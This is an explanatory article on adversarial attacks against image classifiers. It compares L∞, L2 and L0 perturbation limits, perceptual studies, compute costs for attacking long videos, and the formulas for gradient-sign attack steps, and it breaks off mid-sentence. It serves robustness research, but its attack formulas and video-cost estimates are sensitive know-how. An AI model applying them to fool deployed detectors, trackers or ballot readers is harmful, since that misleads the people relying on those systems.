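# Choosing L∞, L2 or L0 limits for adversarial perturbations, and what the choice costs on long videos

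## Distance measures, attack budgets and units of cost

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model err. For an image classifier, the input x is a grid of pixel values, the perturbation δ is a grid of the same size, and their sum x + δ is an adversarial example. People usually don't notice the change. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that Inception v3, a standard image network, labels a microwave after a faint pattern is added. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the same network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The phenomenon is older than deep learning. According to a taxonomy of attacks by NIST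 (2025), the US standards institute, researchers described it for spam filters in 2004, and two groups independently worked out how to construct adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013.

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how one measures it. Most papers use a norm, a formula that combines all the pixel changes into one number. The usual choices are L∞ (the largest single change), L2 (the Euclidean length of the change) and L0 (the number of pixels changed). In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) criticize researchers' tendency to adopt a standard norm by default, without asking how it affects the perturbation. One common argument for L∞ is that attacks under it take less computation. The saving hardly matters for a single photograph, but a minute of video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames,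 and an attacker who treats each frame as a new image repeats the computation 1,800 times.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

C(x) is the label a classifier gives to x, and y is the correct label. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes the two usual goals of an attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so that C(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x + δ) = y*, where y* is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. For a detector with two labels, such as real and fake, the two goals are the same.

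With more than two labels, a targeted attack needs a larger perturbation than an untargeted one. Rony and colleagues ran an L2 attack for 1,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The average targeted perturbation was about twice as large as the untargeted one, and 2.7 times as large for the hardest target label. Testing every target also takes nine attacks per image, one for each wrong label.

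The attacker's access to the model matters at least as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute anything from them. NIST's definition also includes the training data, but only the architecture and weights matter for perturbations. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which are either confidence scores or, in the harder version, just the final label. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Researchers assume white-box access because it tests a model against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner add that the assumption is more realistic than it seems, because an attacker with black-box access can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the result against the original.

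White-box access is useful mainly because it gives the attacker the gradient. The loss J(x, y) is low when the model is confident that input x has its correct label y, and it rises as the model goes wrong. The gradient of J with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if only that value increased. If an entry is 2, raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

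Computing the gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels. One backward pass gives every entry of the gradient. A black-box attacker who estimated the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would need over 3,000 queries for a single CIFAR-10 image. According to NIST, more efficient black-box methods now typically complete a whole attack in under 1,000 queries.

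### Three measures of distortion

By convention pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per value, 1/255 apart, so a change of 8/255, or about 0.031, is eight grey levels. Let n be the number of values in the image: one per pixel in greyscale, three per pixel in colour (red, green and blue). A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 × 32 pixels and has n = 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072. For a perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), the definitions are:

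- L∞(δ) = max |δᵢ|
- L2(δ) = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L0(δ) = the number of entries i for which δᵢ ≠ 0

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that an L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel but lets the attacker alter all of them. L2 can stay low when many pixels change slightly. L0 ignores the size of the changes, so turning a black pixel white counts the same under an L0 limit as changing it slightly.

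L2 and L∞ are both p-norms, (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where L2 is the case p = 2 and L∞ is the limit as p goes to infinity. Carlini and Wagner mistakenly describe L2 as a root-mean-square distance. L2 sums the squared changes without averaging them, so it grows with the number of altered pixels.

L0 is called a norm but is not strictly one. Halving every change in a perturbation halves its L2 and L∞ distortions, as a true norm requires, but leaves L0 unchanged. L0 also takes only whole-number values, so it provides no useful gradient to follow. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero*, a paper on an L0 attack, that finding the smallest L0 solution is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, so practical attacks approximate the solution.

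Two perturbations of a four-pixel greyscale image show how far the measures can disagree:

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, 0) | 3 | 0.052 | 0.03 |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The faint three-pixel change is much smaller than the one-pixel change under L2 and L∞, but three times as large under L0. L2 and L∞ can also rank changes in opposite orders. For example, (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) has a lower L∞ distortion than (0.05, 0, 0, 0) but a higher L2 distortion, 0.06 against 0.05.

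Still, L2 and L∞ constrain each other. For any perturbation of n values,

L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ √n · L∞.

The sum of squares is at least its largest term and at most n times that term, so taking square roots gives the inequality. The left bound is exact when only one value changes, and the right bound is exact when all n values change by the same amount. The two bounds are far apart for images. On a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L2 distortion of up to 1.74. On a 299 × 299 colour image, the input size for Inception v3, the same budget permits up to 16.2.

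A budget can therefore only be interpreted if its norm is known. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand L∞ attacks. The median perturbation that fooled it had 8 changed values under L0, a length of 0.61 under L2, and a largest change of 0.032 under L∞. These numbers don't show which attack is the gentlest. Duhme and colleagues observe that researchers often pick the size of the budget, ε, arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few pictures. For each norm, they instead choose the ε that reduces the model's accuracy to a third of its usual level.

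Papers also differ in what they count for L0. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, as do Croce and Hein (2019) in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, and a pixel counts as changed if any of its three colour values changes. The σ-zero attack of Cinà and colleagues counts each colour value separately, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Changing all three colour values of one pixel therefore counts as 1 in some papers and 3 in others, and a count of 30 colour values can mean 10 to 30 changed pixels.

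### Two problems an attacker can pose

Write ‖δ‖ for the distortion under whichever norm the attacker has chosen. In the fixed-budget problem the attacker sets the limit first and does as much damage as possible inside it:

maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and pixel values within [0, 1].

In the minimum-norm problem the attacker insists on an error and makes the perturbation as small as possible:

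minimise ‖δ‖, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and pixel values within [0, 1].

The formulas show the untargeted versions. (Some authors, Pintor and colleagues among them, call fixed-budget attacks "maximum-confidence" attacks.)

Rony and colleagues explain why the minimum-norm problem is harder than the fixed-budget problem. Both limits in the fixed-budget problem apply to δ itself, so if a step carries the perturbation outside the permitted region, a simple operation brings it back, such as clipping every entry to between −ε and ε under L∞. The minimum-norm problem instead constrains the model's prediction, and no comparable operation moves an image to the nearest point that the model misclassifies. The predicted label doesn't help either, because it changes abruptly at a decision boundary and its gradient is zero on either side.

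Attackers commonly fold the condition that the model must be fooled into the objective. They minimise the squared distortion plus a constant c times a term that falls as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with more distortion than necessary. The attacker doesn't know the right c in advance, so they run the whole optimisation, adjust c based on the result and run it again. The Carlini-Wagner attacks work this way. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for images of handwritten digits ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, a factor of about 65,000.

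Some newer attacks still search for the budget, but they avoid the outer loop and need much less computation. They run once, and at every step they shrink the budget if the current image already fools the model and increase it if not.

L∞ attacks also require a search when the goal is to find the smallest perturbation that works. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks. To make fixed-budget attacks comparable with minimum-norm ones, they searched for the smallest ε at which each fixed-budget attack worked. They doubled or halved ε until they had a range containing that value, then narrowed the range by bisection, using ten runs in all. The total computation stayed the same, so each run got roughly a tenth of it.

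Finding the smallest successful perturbation for every test image takes extra work, but Pintor and colleagues point out that it gives the model's accuracy at any budget. The attacker only has to count the images whose smallest successful perturbation exceeds that budget. A fixed-budget attack has to be rerun for each ε.

### Counting the cost

A description of an attacker should include computational effort as well as goal and access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort among an attacker's capabilities, along with knowledge and limits on the perturbation. For a white-box attack, this effort is naturally measured in gradient evaluations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass through the model for one image. FGSM, the one-step gradient-sign attack, uses one gradient evaluation per image.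 In Rony and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack at its full setting used an average of 36,009 per image.

Published query counts can't always be compared directly, because papers count differently. Pintor and colleagues use "query" for a forward pass, so 1,000 of their steps make 1,000 queries. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes separately, so the same 1,000 steps make 2,000. The number of passes per step also varies, since some library versions of well-known attacks make two backward passes per step where one would do. For an attack that never computes a gradient, the σ-zero paper allows two forward passes for every gradient evaluation by the attacks it is compared with. This convention is reasonable but slightly rough, because a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass.

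Running time in seconds depends on much besides the attack, especially the model and the image size. Rony and colleagues ran the same attack on three datasets using a single graphics card, with 100 gradient evaluations for each of 1,000 images. It took 1.5 seconds on handwritten digits, 4.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 593.6 seconds on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs. They gave no times for a competing attack, DeepFool, because the available code processed images one at a time on a CPU, which would have made the comparison unfair.

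Code and batching (processing many images at once) can matter just as much. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues timed two iterated gradient-sign attacks, from different software libraries, under L∞ on CIFAR-10. Both used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes per image, but one took 692.3 seconds and the other 281.8. The norm, the goal and the number of steps do not explain this 2.5-fold difference. When the attacks processed one image at a time, their run times were within two per cent of each other. The likely explanation is that only the faster library lets each image in a batch have its own ε, which the search for the smallest budget needs.

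The choice of norm barely changes how long each step of an attack takes. The attack of Pintor and colleagues runs under all three norms on the same machine, and on the CIFAR-10 model from the earlier example, each query took 26.3 milliseconds under L0, 24.9 under L2 and 24.8 under L∞. Any large difference in running time therefore has to come from the number of steps. The usual comparisons don't isolate the effect of the norm, because the problem being solved and the number of steps change with it. The familiar L∞ attacks mostly solve the fixed-budget problem in few steps, while the familiar L2 and L0 attacks mostly solve the minimum-norm problem in many.

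## Why the largest change to any pixel became the usual limit

The habit of limiting L∞ distortion began with an argument about how finely cameras record light. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made that argument and introduced FGSM, the one-step gradient-sign attack. In the 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow named it as the paper that advocated the norm. But the argument only justifies changes of less than one grey level. Today's usual limits are eight or sixteen levels, so they need another justification.

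### Changes too small for a camera to record

An ordinary image file discards any detail finer than one grey level, or 1/255 of the pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that if every entry of a perturbation δ is smaller than that, a classifier should not respond differently to an image x and to x + δ, because the camera or the image file would have discarded the difference. This condition applies to each pixel value separately, which makes it an L∞ limit. No L2 limit is equivalent. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 distortion of 0.1 can mean changing every value by about half a grey level, or changing a single value by 25 levels.

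Classifiers do react to very small changes, and the paper explains why with a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding δ shifts this score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the term wᵢδᵢ can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that maximum when δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). All the inputs can do this at once, so the largest possible shift is

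ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. (The paper prints the best perturbation as sign(w), without the factor ε, but the result includes it.) The L∞ distortion stays at ε however many inputs there are, while the shift grows with n. A change of one grey level can move the score by 12m on a CIFAR-10 image and by more than 1,050m on a 299 × 299 colour image.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every value moves up or down by ε at random and the weights are of similar size, the typical shift is about εm√n. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 of the shift from a perturbation whose signs match the weights. A classifier can therefore be accurate on images with ordinary camera noise and still misclassify images that an attacker has perturbed.

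Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on logistic regression, a linear model for which the gradient-sign perturbation is exactly the worst one the limit allows. Their model misclassified 1.6 per cent of handwritten 3s and 7s, and 99 per cent when the images were perturbed with ε = 0.25.

The derivation has two limitations. First, designers usually give networks with more inputs smaller starting weights, often in proportion to 1/√n. If the trained weights keep that scale, the shift grows with √n instead of n. Second, the derivation doesn't show that L∞ attacks do more damage than L2 attacks. Under an L2 budget B, the best perturbation is proportional to the weights w and shifts the score by B times the L2 length of w. An L∞ perturbation that changes every value by ε has L2 length ε√n. An L2 attack with that budget always shifts the score by at least εmn, which is the shift the L∞ attack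 produces. Having many inputs makes a linear model vulnerable under either norm, so the argument for L∞ in particular depends on the camera.

### From one grey level to eight or sixteen

The argument requires changes smaller than one grey level, and the best-known picture in the 2014 paper comes close to meeting that requirement. Its ε of 0.007 equals one grey level after GoogLeNet, the image network under attack, rescales its input. That is slightly too large, because an image file can record a change of exactly one level.

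Elsewhere in the paper the budgets are much larger. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a network that normally made few mistakes misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15 per cent, although the researchers had rescaled those images, so 0.1 doesn't translate directly into grey levels. The paper defends the MNIST budget in a footnote, on the grounds that nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank paper, so a classifier ought to tolerate changes within a range 0.5 wide, and that people can still read the digits. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on what people can recognise rather than on sensor precision.

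Ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour, so they preserve changes of 8/255 and 16/255. A camera that discarded changes of 8/255 would record only about 32 levels per colour, and one that discarded changes of 16/255 would record about 16.

In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow gives a better reason for the larger budgets. Researchers need correct labels to score a classifier on attacked images, and asking people to label every one is slow and expensive. They can instead copy the label from the original image, provided the attack hasn't changed what the image shows. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, because a larger ε tests the model on more images. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that perturbations are meant to be imperceptible. He also describes the exercise as a toy game for basic research, not a model of real security threats.

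In the lecture, Goodfellow used MNIST to argue that L∞ is a better norm than L2 for deciding when a changed image can keep its original label. He looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. Under L2, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 leaves it recognizable as a 4 but moves it 4.8 under L2, so a limit that allows the noise also allows changing a 4 into a 9. L0 has the same problem, since the noise changes all 784 pixels while the closest pair of different digits differs in only 63. L∞ avoids this problem by limiting the change to each pixel, which prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole change in one stroke. Under L∞, the closest pair is 0.76 apart, while the noise is at most 0.3.

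This is one example from one unusual dataset. Goodfellow concedes that L0 does better in other examples and says that L∞ is mainly relevant to recognising objects in images. His lecture does not establish 8/255 as the right limit for photographs.

### The practical case for L∞

Researchers often adopt an L∞ limit of 8/255 without explanation, but *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains why it uses L∞. The attack fills driving video with phantom objects to slow the tracking stage of software that detects and follows objects. In one example, the number of detections rises from 7 to 40. The paper uses L∞ because it gives a worst-case bound for every pixel and is the convention in both robustness research and earlier attacks on processing speed.

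An L∞ limit has the advantage of bounding the change to every pixel. SlowTrack, an earlier attack on trackers, reports an average L2 distortion of about 0.021, but an average doesn't limit the change to any one pixel. Gu and colleagues point out that this average is not directly comparable to an L∞ limit.

L∞ is also easy to enforce. After each step, TrackFlood clips δ to the budget and then keeps the result a valid image. Both limits apply to each pixel value separately, so an attack can satisfy them by clipping each value once, to the range from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). Under L2, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is within budget. Cutting off values below 0 or above 1 then shortens it further, which can leave part of the budget unused. Some attacks for other norms handle both limits properly, but their steps are more complicated, and one needs time proportional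 to n log n to solve for each step. These differences affect programming more than running time, because computing a gradient takes far longer than these operations.

Another advantage is that the limit doesn't depend on image size. A limit of eight grey levels allows the same change to each pixel in a thumbnail as in a film frame, whereas an L2 limit has to grow with √n to do the same. But by the εmn argument, an attacker with the same ε can do more with a larger image, at least if the weights don't shrink to compensate.

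Finally, a shared budget makes results comparable, which is a good reason to keep the convention but doesn't justify the original choice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models that resist attack, uses 8/255 for its L∞ results on CIFAR-10, so a new paper that uses 8/255 can be compared with dozens of others.

A shared limit also lets researchers compare an attack fairly with random noise in the same experiment. Gu and colleagues did this at 8/255 on six frames. The detector found an average of 7.5 objects in the clean frames, 7.3 and 7.7 under two kinds of noise, and 10.5 under attack. One kind of noise moved every value by the full eight levels, the largest change under L2 that the limit allows. The extra detections seem to come from the direction of the perturbation, though the researchers acknowledge that six frames are very few.

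None of these reasons concerns human vision. Gu and colleagues also call changes within their budget imperceptible, but that is a separate claim that needs evidence from viewers.

### Whether people still see the same object

An attacked image can keep the original's label only if people still recognise what it shows. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small distortion guarantees this. They recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform and ran a separate study for each norm. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images.

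Some participants saw unaltered images, and some saw ordinary adversarial images, designed to fool only a neural network. Others saw images designed to mislead people as well, with about the same amount of distortion. For L0, a member of the team made these by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For L2 and L∞, the researchers used an attack that also steered towards images that looked less like the original. The table gives the share of labels that participants got right.

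| Norm | Images | Distortion | Unaltered | Designed to fool the network | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Handwritten digits | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Under every norm, two images with similar distortion could look completely different to people. The L0 result is the most dramatic, because a few well-placed pixels turn one digit into another. Images can also look similar when the distortion is large. In Sharif and colleagues' examples, slightly shifted or rotated CIFAR-10 images still show the same animal, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values have changed and the L∞ distortion is 0.87 or more.

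The table can't be used to rank the norms, because the images and the limits differ. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, three times the usual 8/255. The L2 limit of 6 is larger still, since no perturbation within the L∞ limit could reach that L2 distortion on these images. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by trial because they found no published L2 limit for what people can't see. They accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people.

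*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) also provides evidence at 8/255. The researchers attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Their target was a model they had trained to resist attack, the best available at the time, and it misclassified 2,629 of the images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629. The three people were right about 64 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher on the unattacked versions.

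The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7 per cent of the test set. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90 per cent.

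Three labellers from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample, and seeing the attacked images first may have helped them label the clean ones. Attacks on ordinary models probably produce fewer invalid images, because a model that resists attack can usually be fooled only by changes that look meaningful. Even so, 8/255 fails Goodfellow's own test for some 32 × 32 images because it is too large to guarantee that the label stays correct.

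People make fewer errors when labelling larger attacked photographs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used 256 × 256 photographs and limited the change to any pixel to 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels. Participants who labelled single attacked images made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels.

The same researchers found a subtler effect by showing people two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, each version had a perturbation aimed at a different wrong class, and 389 participants had to say, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. With perturbations limited to two grey levels, they chose the picture that the attack had pushed towards that class 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The effect is tiny but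 statistically reliable, and it grew as the limit was raised. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose that picture 85.3 per cent of the time.

Another of their experiments, with 396 participants, is stronger evidence against using norms to measure appearance. In each pair of pictures, one had the adversarial perturbation and the other had its mirror image. Mirroring a perturbation leaves its L0, L2 and L∞ distortions unchanged. Participants still favoured the picture with the unmirrored perturbation when asked which looked more like the target class. In a control test, they also found that picture more distorted. No norm of this kind can measure the difference, because its value doesn't depend on where in the image the changes fall.

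### Whether people notice the change

People may recognise an object and still see that someone has tampered with the picture. The evidence on whether they notice tampering comes from smaller studies, and the results depend on the images and on how closely viewers look.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes attacks on AI models that interpret images. It reports a test in which viewers tried to tell 25 attacked photographs from 25 clean ones. At a limit of 16/255, viewers spotted 42 per cent of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the clean ones. At 8/255, they spotted 27 per cent and wrongly flagged 7 per cent, so they still did better than guessing.

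In the user study of *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), viewers trying to detect changes to face photographs were right 60.8 per cent of the time at 8/255 and did no better than chance at 4/255. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that its researchers saw changes to machine-read ballots at 16/255 but not at 8/255. A panel of six election security experts in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) was more lenient, accepting 16/255 as imperceptible on physical examples, along with an L2 distortion of 2 and an L0 setting of k = 1.

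So alert viewers begin to notice changes at roughly eight levels, and changes of sixteen are often visible. But even at a fixed budget, visibility varies a great deal with the attack. In the study that tested photographs at 8/255 and 16/255, ten people also saw images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and were asked to pick the half that looked most altered. They picked 84 per cent of the images from AnyAttack, 54 per cent from SSA-CWA, and 30 and 32 per cent from the other two. Since they had to pick exactly half, these figures only rank the attacks and don't measure how often people would notice each one unprompted. L2 doesn't predict the ranking either. SSA-CWA had a slightly larger L2 distortion than AnyAttack (0.061 against 0.057 on the paper's scale), but people picked it much less often.

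### Where each kind of change shows

Under an L0 limit, an attacker can change only a few pixels and must move each one a long way, as the linear model shows. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the changes to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can total about 96 (3,072 × 8/255). If the attacker may alter only 30 values, each by at most 1, the total can't exceed 30. Choosing the inputs with the largest weights makes up some of the difference, but the attacker will still push most of the chosen pixels close to black, white or a pure colour. A single bright dot stands out because it differs so much from its neighbours. Some L0 attacks, such as those of Croce and Hein, therefore limit the size of each change as well.

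L∞ perturbations have the opposite weakness. The cap is the same for every pixel, so a gradient-sign attack changes a clear sky as much as it changes grass or fur. In the sky, one pixel can rise by eight levels while its neighbour falls by eight, which leaves visible grain in an area that was even. The same pattern is hard to see on fur because fur already varies naturally.

*Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same trade-off. It says that L0 attacks leave changed pixels visible to the naked eye, while L2 and L∞ attacks spread tiny changes across the image that ordinary image processing can remove more easily. Its claim that L∞ attacks have to change every pixel is too strong, because the limit allows every pixel to change but doesn't require it.

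Norms between the usual choices offer a compromise. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1, where the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, to 2 in steps of 0.05, using nine network designs and four image datasets. They measured each perturbation's sparsity (how far it concentrated on a few pixels) and smoothness (how gradually it varied from place to place).

One of their sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, compares the sum of the absolute changes with the L2 length:

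(√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

The sparsity score is 1 when a single value changes and 0 when all values change by the same amount, so a full gradient-sign perturbation scores 0, the minimum. Smoothness was measured by blurring the perturbation and checking how much it changed, because blurring barely changes a smooth one.

Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at around 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3, rather than at 1 as one might expect, and fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. The best balance between the two was usually at a p between 1.3 and 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, clustered around 1.3, while those for transformer-based networks were mostly 1.4 to 1.5. When p was close to 1, attacks on models trained to resist them had to change a much larger share of the pixels.

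Part of the pattern comes from the algorithm rather than the norm. Eilers and colleagues used one attack at p = 1 and another for p = 1.01 and above, and both sparsity and smoothness jumped between those two nearly identical values. They didn't test L∞ or show the images to anyone. Their results are good evidence that p changes the shape of a perturbation, but much weaker evidence about which perturbations people would overlook.

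### Measures built to match perception

Perceptual metrics are designed to measure how different two images look. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows of the images, and gives identical images a score of 1. LPIPS, a learned metric, runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. It gives identical images a score of 0. Unlike norms of the pixel changes, both metrics take account of where in the image a change falls.

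They also allow comparisons with everyday edits. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), images attacked at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, close to the 0.074 produced by cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. Saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. The paper does not claim that the perturbation is invisible, because close inspection revealed it in a minority of images.

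In *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, distortion rose quickly with the L∞ budget. Average LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distortion, was 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. According to the paper, an L∞ bound alone doesn't quantify how much an image changes, and a low LPIPS doesn't prove that people can't see the perturbation.

That caution is justified, because perceptual metrics can also be wrong. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, and 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another actor's face swapped in. Adding plain noise to the originals gave lower scores, 0.77 and 0.87. Conversely, one of their slightly shifted images scored only 0.36 against the original. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026)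 reports low LPIPS values for JPEG compression that had introduced significant artefacts. It also shows that the two metrics can disagree, since two versions of an attack with equal budgets and equal success had LPIPS values of about 0.24 and 0.38, while SSIM was about 0.96 for both. Sharif and colleagues recommend testing on people as well as using metrics, and that advice still holds.

Checking an L∞ limit takes one comparison per pixel value, while computing LPIPS requires running a neural network. LPIPS adds more computation if the attacker wants to keep it low during the attack, because every step then needs a forward and a backward pass through the metric's network as well as through the target. This roughly doubles the work if the two networks are of similar size. LPIPS also has no simple equivalent of clipping to bring an image back within the limit, so the attacker has to add a penalty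 to the objective and search for the right weight, much as in a minimum-norm attack.

A 40-step attack on each frame of a one-minute video at 30 frames a second would need 72,000 additional gradient evaluations, not counting any search for the penalty weight. An attacker who keeps the L∞ limit and measures LPIPS only on the finished frames needs two forward passes per frame, or 3,600 in all.

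## How gradient-sign attacks work

A gradient-sign attack treats the loss as a straight line near the original image. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation δ,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g·δ,

where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ is the predicted rise in the loss, or gain. An attacker who trusts this approximation has no searching to do, because under each of the usual norms a short formula gives the δ with the largest gain.

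### The best single step under each norm

Under an L∞ limit, every pixel value has its own allowance of ε. The best step is the one that shifts a linear model's score by εmn, with g in place of the weights:

δ = ε·sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁.

Under an L2 limit, all the values draw on one shared allowance. Of all the perturbations of length ε, the one that points in the same direction as g has the largest gain:

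δ = εg/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

Each value now changes in proportion to its gradient.

An L0 limit lets the attacker change k values by any amount within the valid range of 0 to 1, so a value xᵢ can rise by at most 1 − xᵢ and fall by at most xᵢ. The attacker multiplies the size of each gradient entry by how far the corresponding value can move in the direction of the entry's sign. The attacker then chooses the k values with the largest products and moves each one all the way to 0 or 1. If L0 counts whole pixels, the attacker adds the products for each pixel's three colour values before choosing.

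Take a greyscale image of four pixels, all at 0.5, with g = (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0):

| Limit | Best step | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.07 |
| L2, ε = 0.1 | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022, 0) | 0.046 |
| L0, k = 1 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.2 |

Under L0, the best pixel to change depends partly on how far each pixel can move before it reaches 0 or 1. If the first pixel were already at 0.95, raising it to 1 would gain only 0.02, and the attacker would do better to lower the second pixel to 0, for a gain of 0.1.

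The three budgets are not equivalent, so the gains in the table can't be used to rank the norms. The L∞ step has an L2 length of 0.173. An L2 step of that length would gain 0.079, more than the L∞ step's 0.07. The one-pixel change has an L2 length of 0.5, and an L2 step of that length would gain 0.229.

Real networks behave the same way. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) attacked a small digit classifier with single L2 steps and single sign steps of equal L2 length. The L2 steps reduced accuracy much more. This result was close to inevitable, because comparing attacks at equal L2 length favours L2 steps.

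L2 can also look weak when its budget isn't comparable to the L∞ budget. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried to make an ImageNet classifier resistant by training it on attacked images. They tested several one-step attacks with the same range of ε, up to 16 grey levels. Taken literally, their L2 formula spreads a total length of 16 over 268,203 values, a typical change of 0.03 grey levels. The network trained on those steps classified 22.5 per cent of images correctly under a 16-level sign attack, no better than an ordinary network, perhaps more because of the budget than the norm.

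The sign step also distorts pixels that have little effect on the model's output. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, attacked a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, with an L∞ limit of 0.25. FGSM produced an error rate of 59.1 per cent. They then scaled up the actual gradient and clipped it to the same limit, so that pixels with almost no gradient barely moved. The error rate was nearly the same, at 58.9 per cent, but the average L2 distortion fell from 4.57 to 4.00 per cent on the paper's scale. FGSM had moved pixels around the border of the image by the full 0.25, although the model gave them almost no weight.

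The L∞ and L2 steps belong to one family. For a limit on any p-norm, a lemma in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) makes each change proportional to

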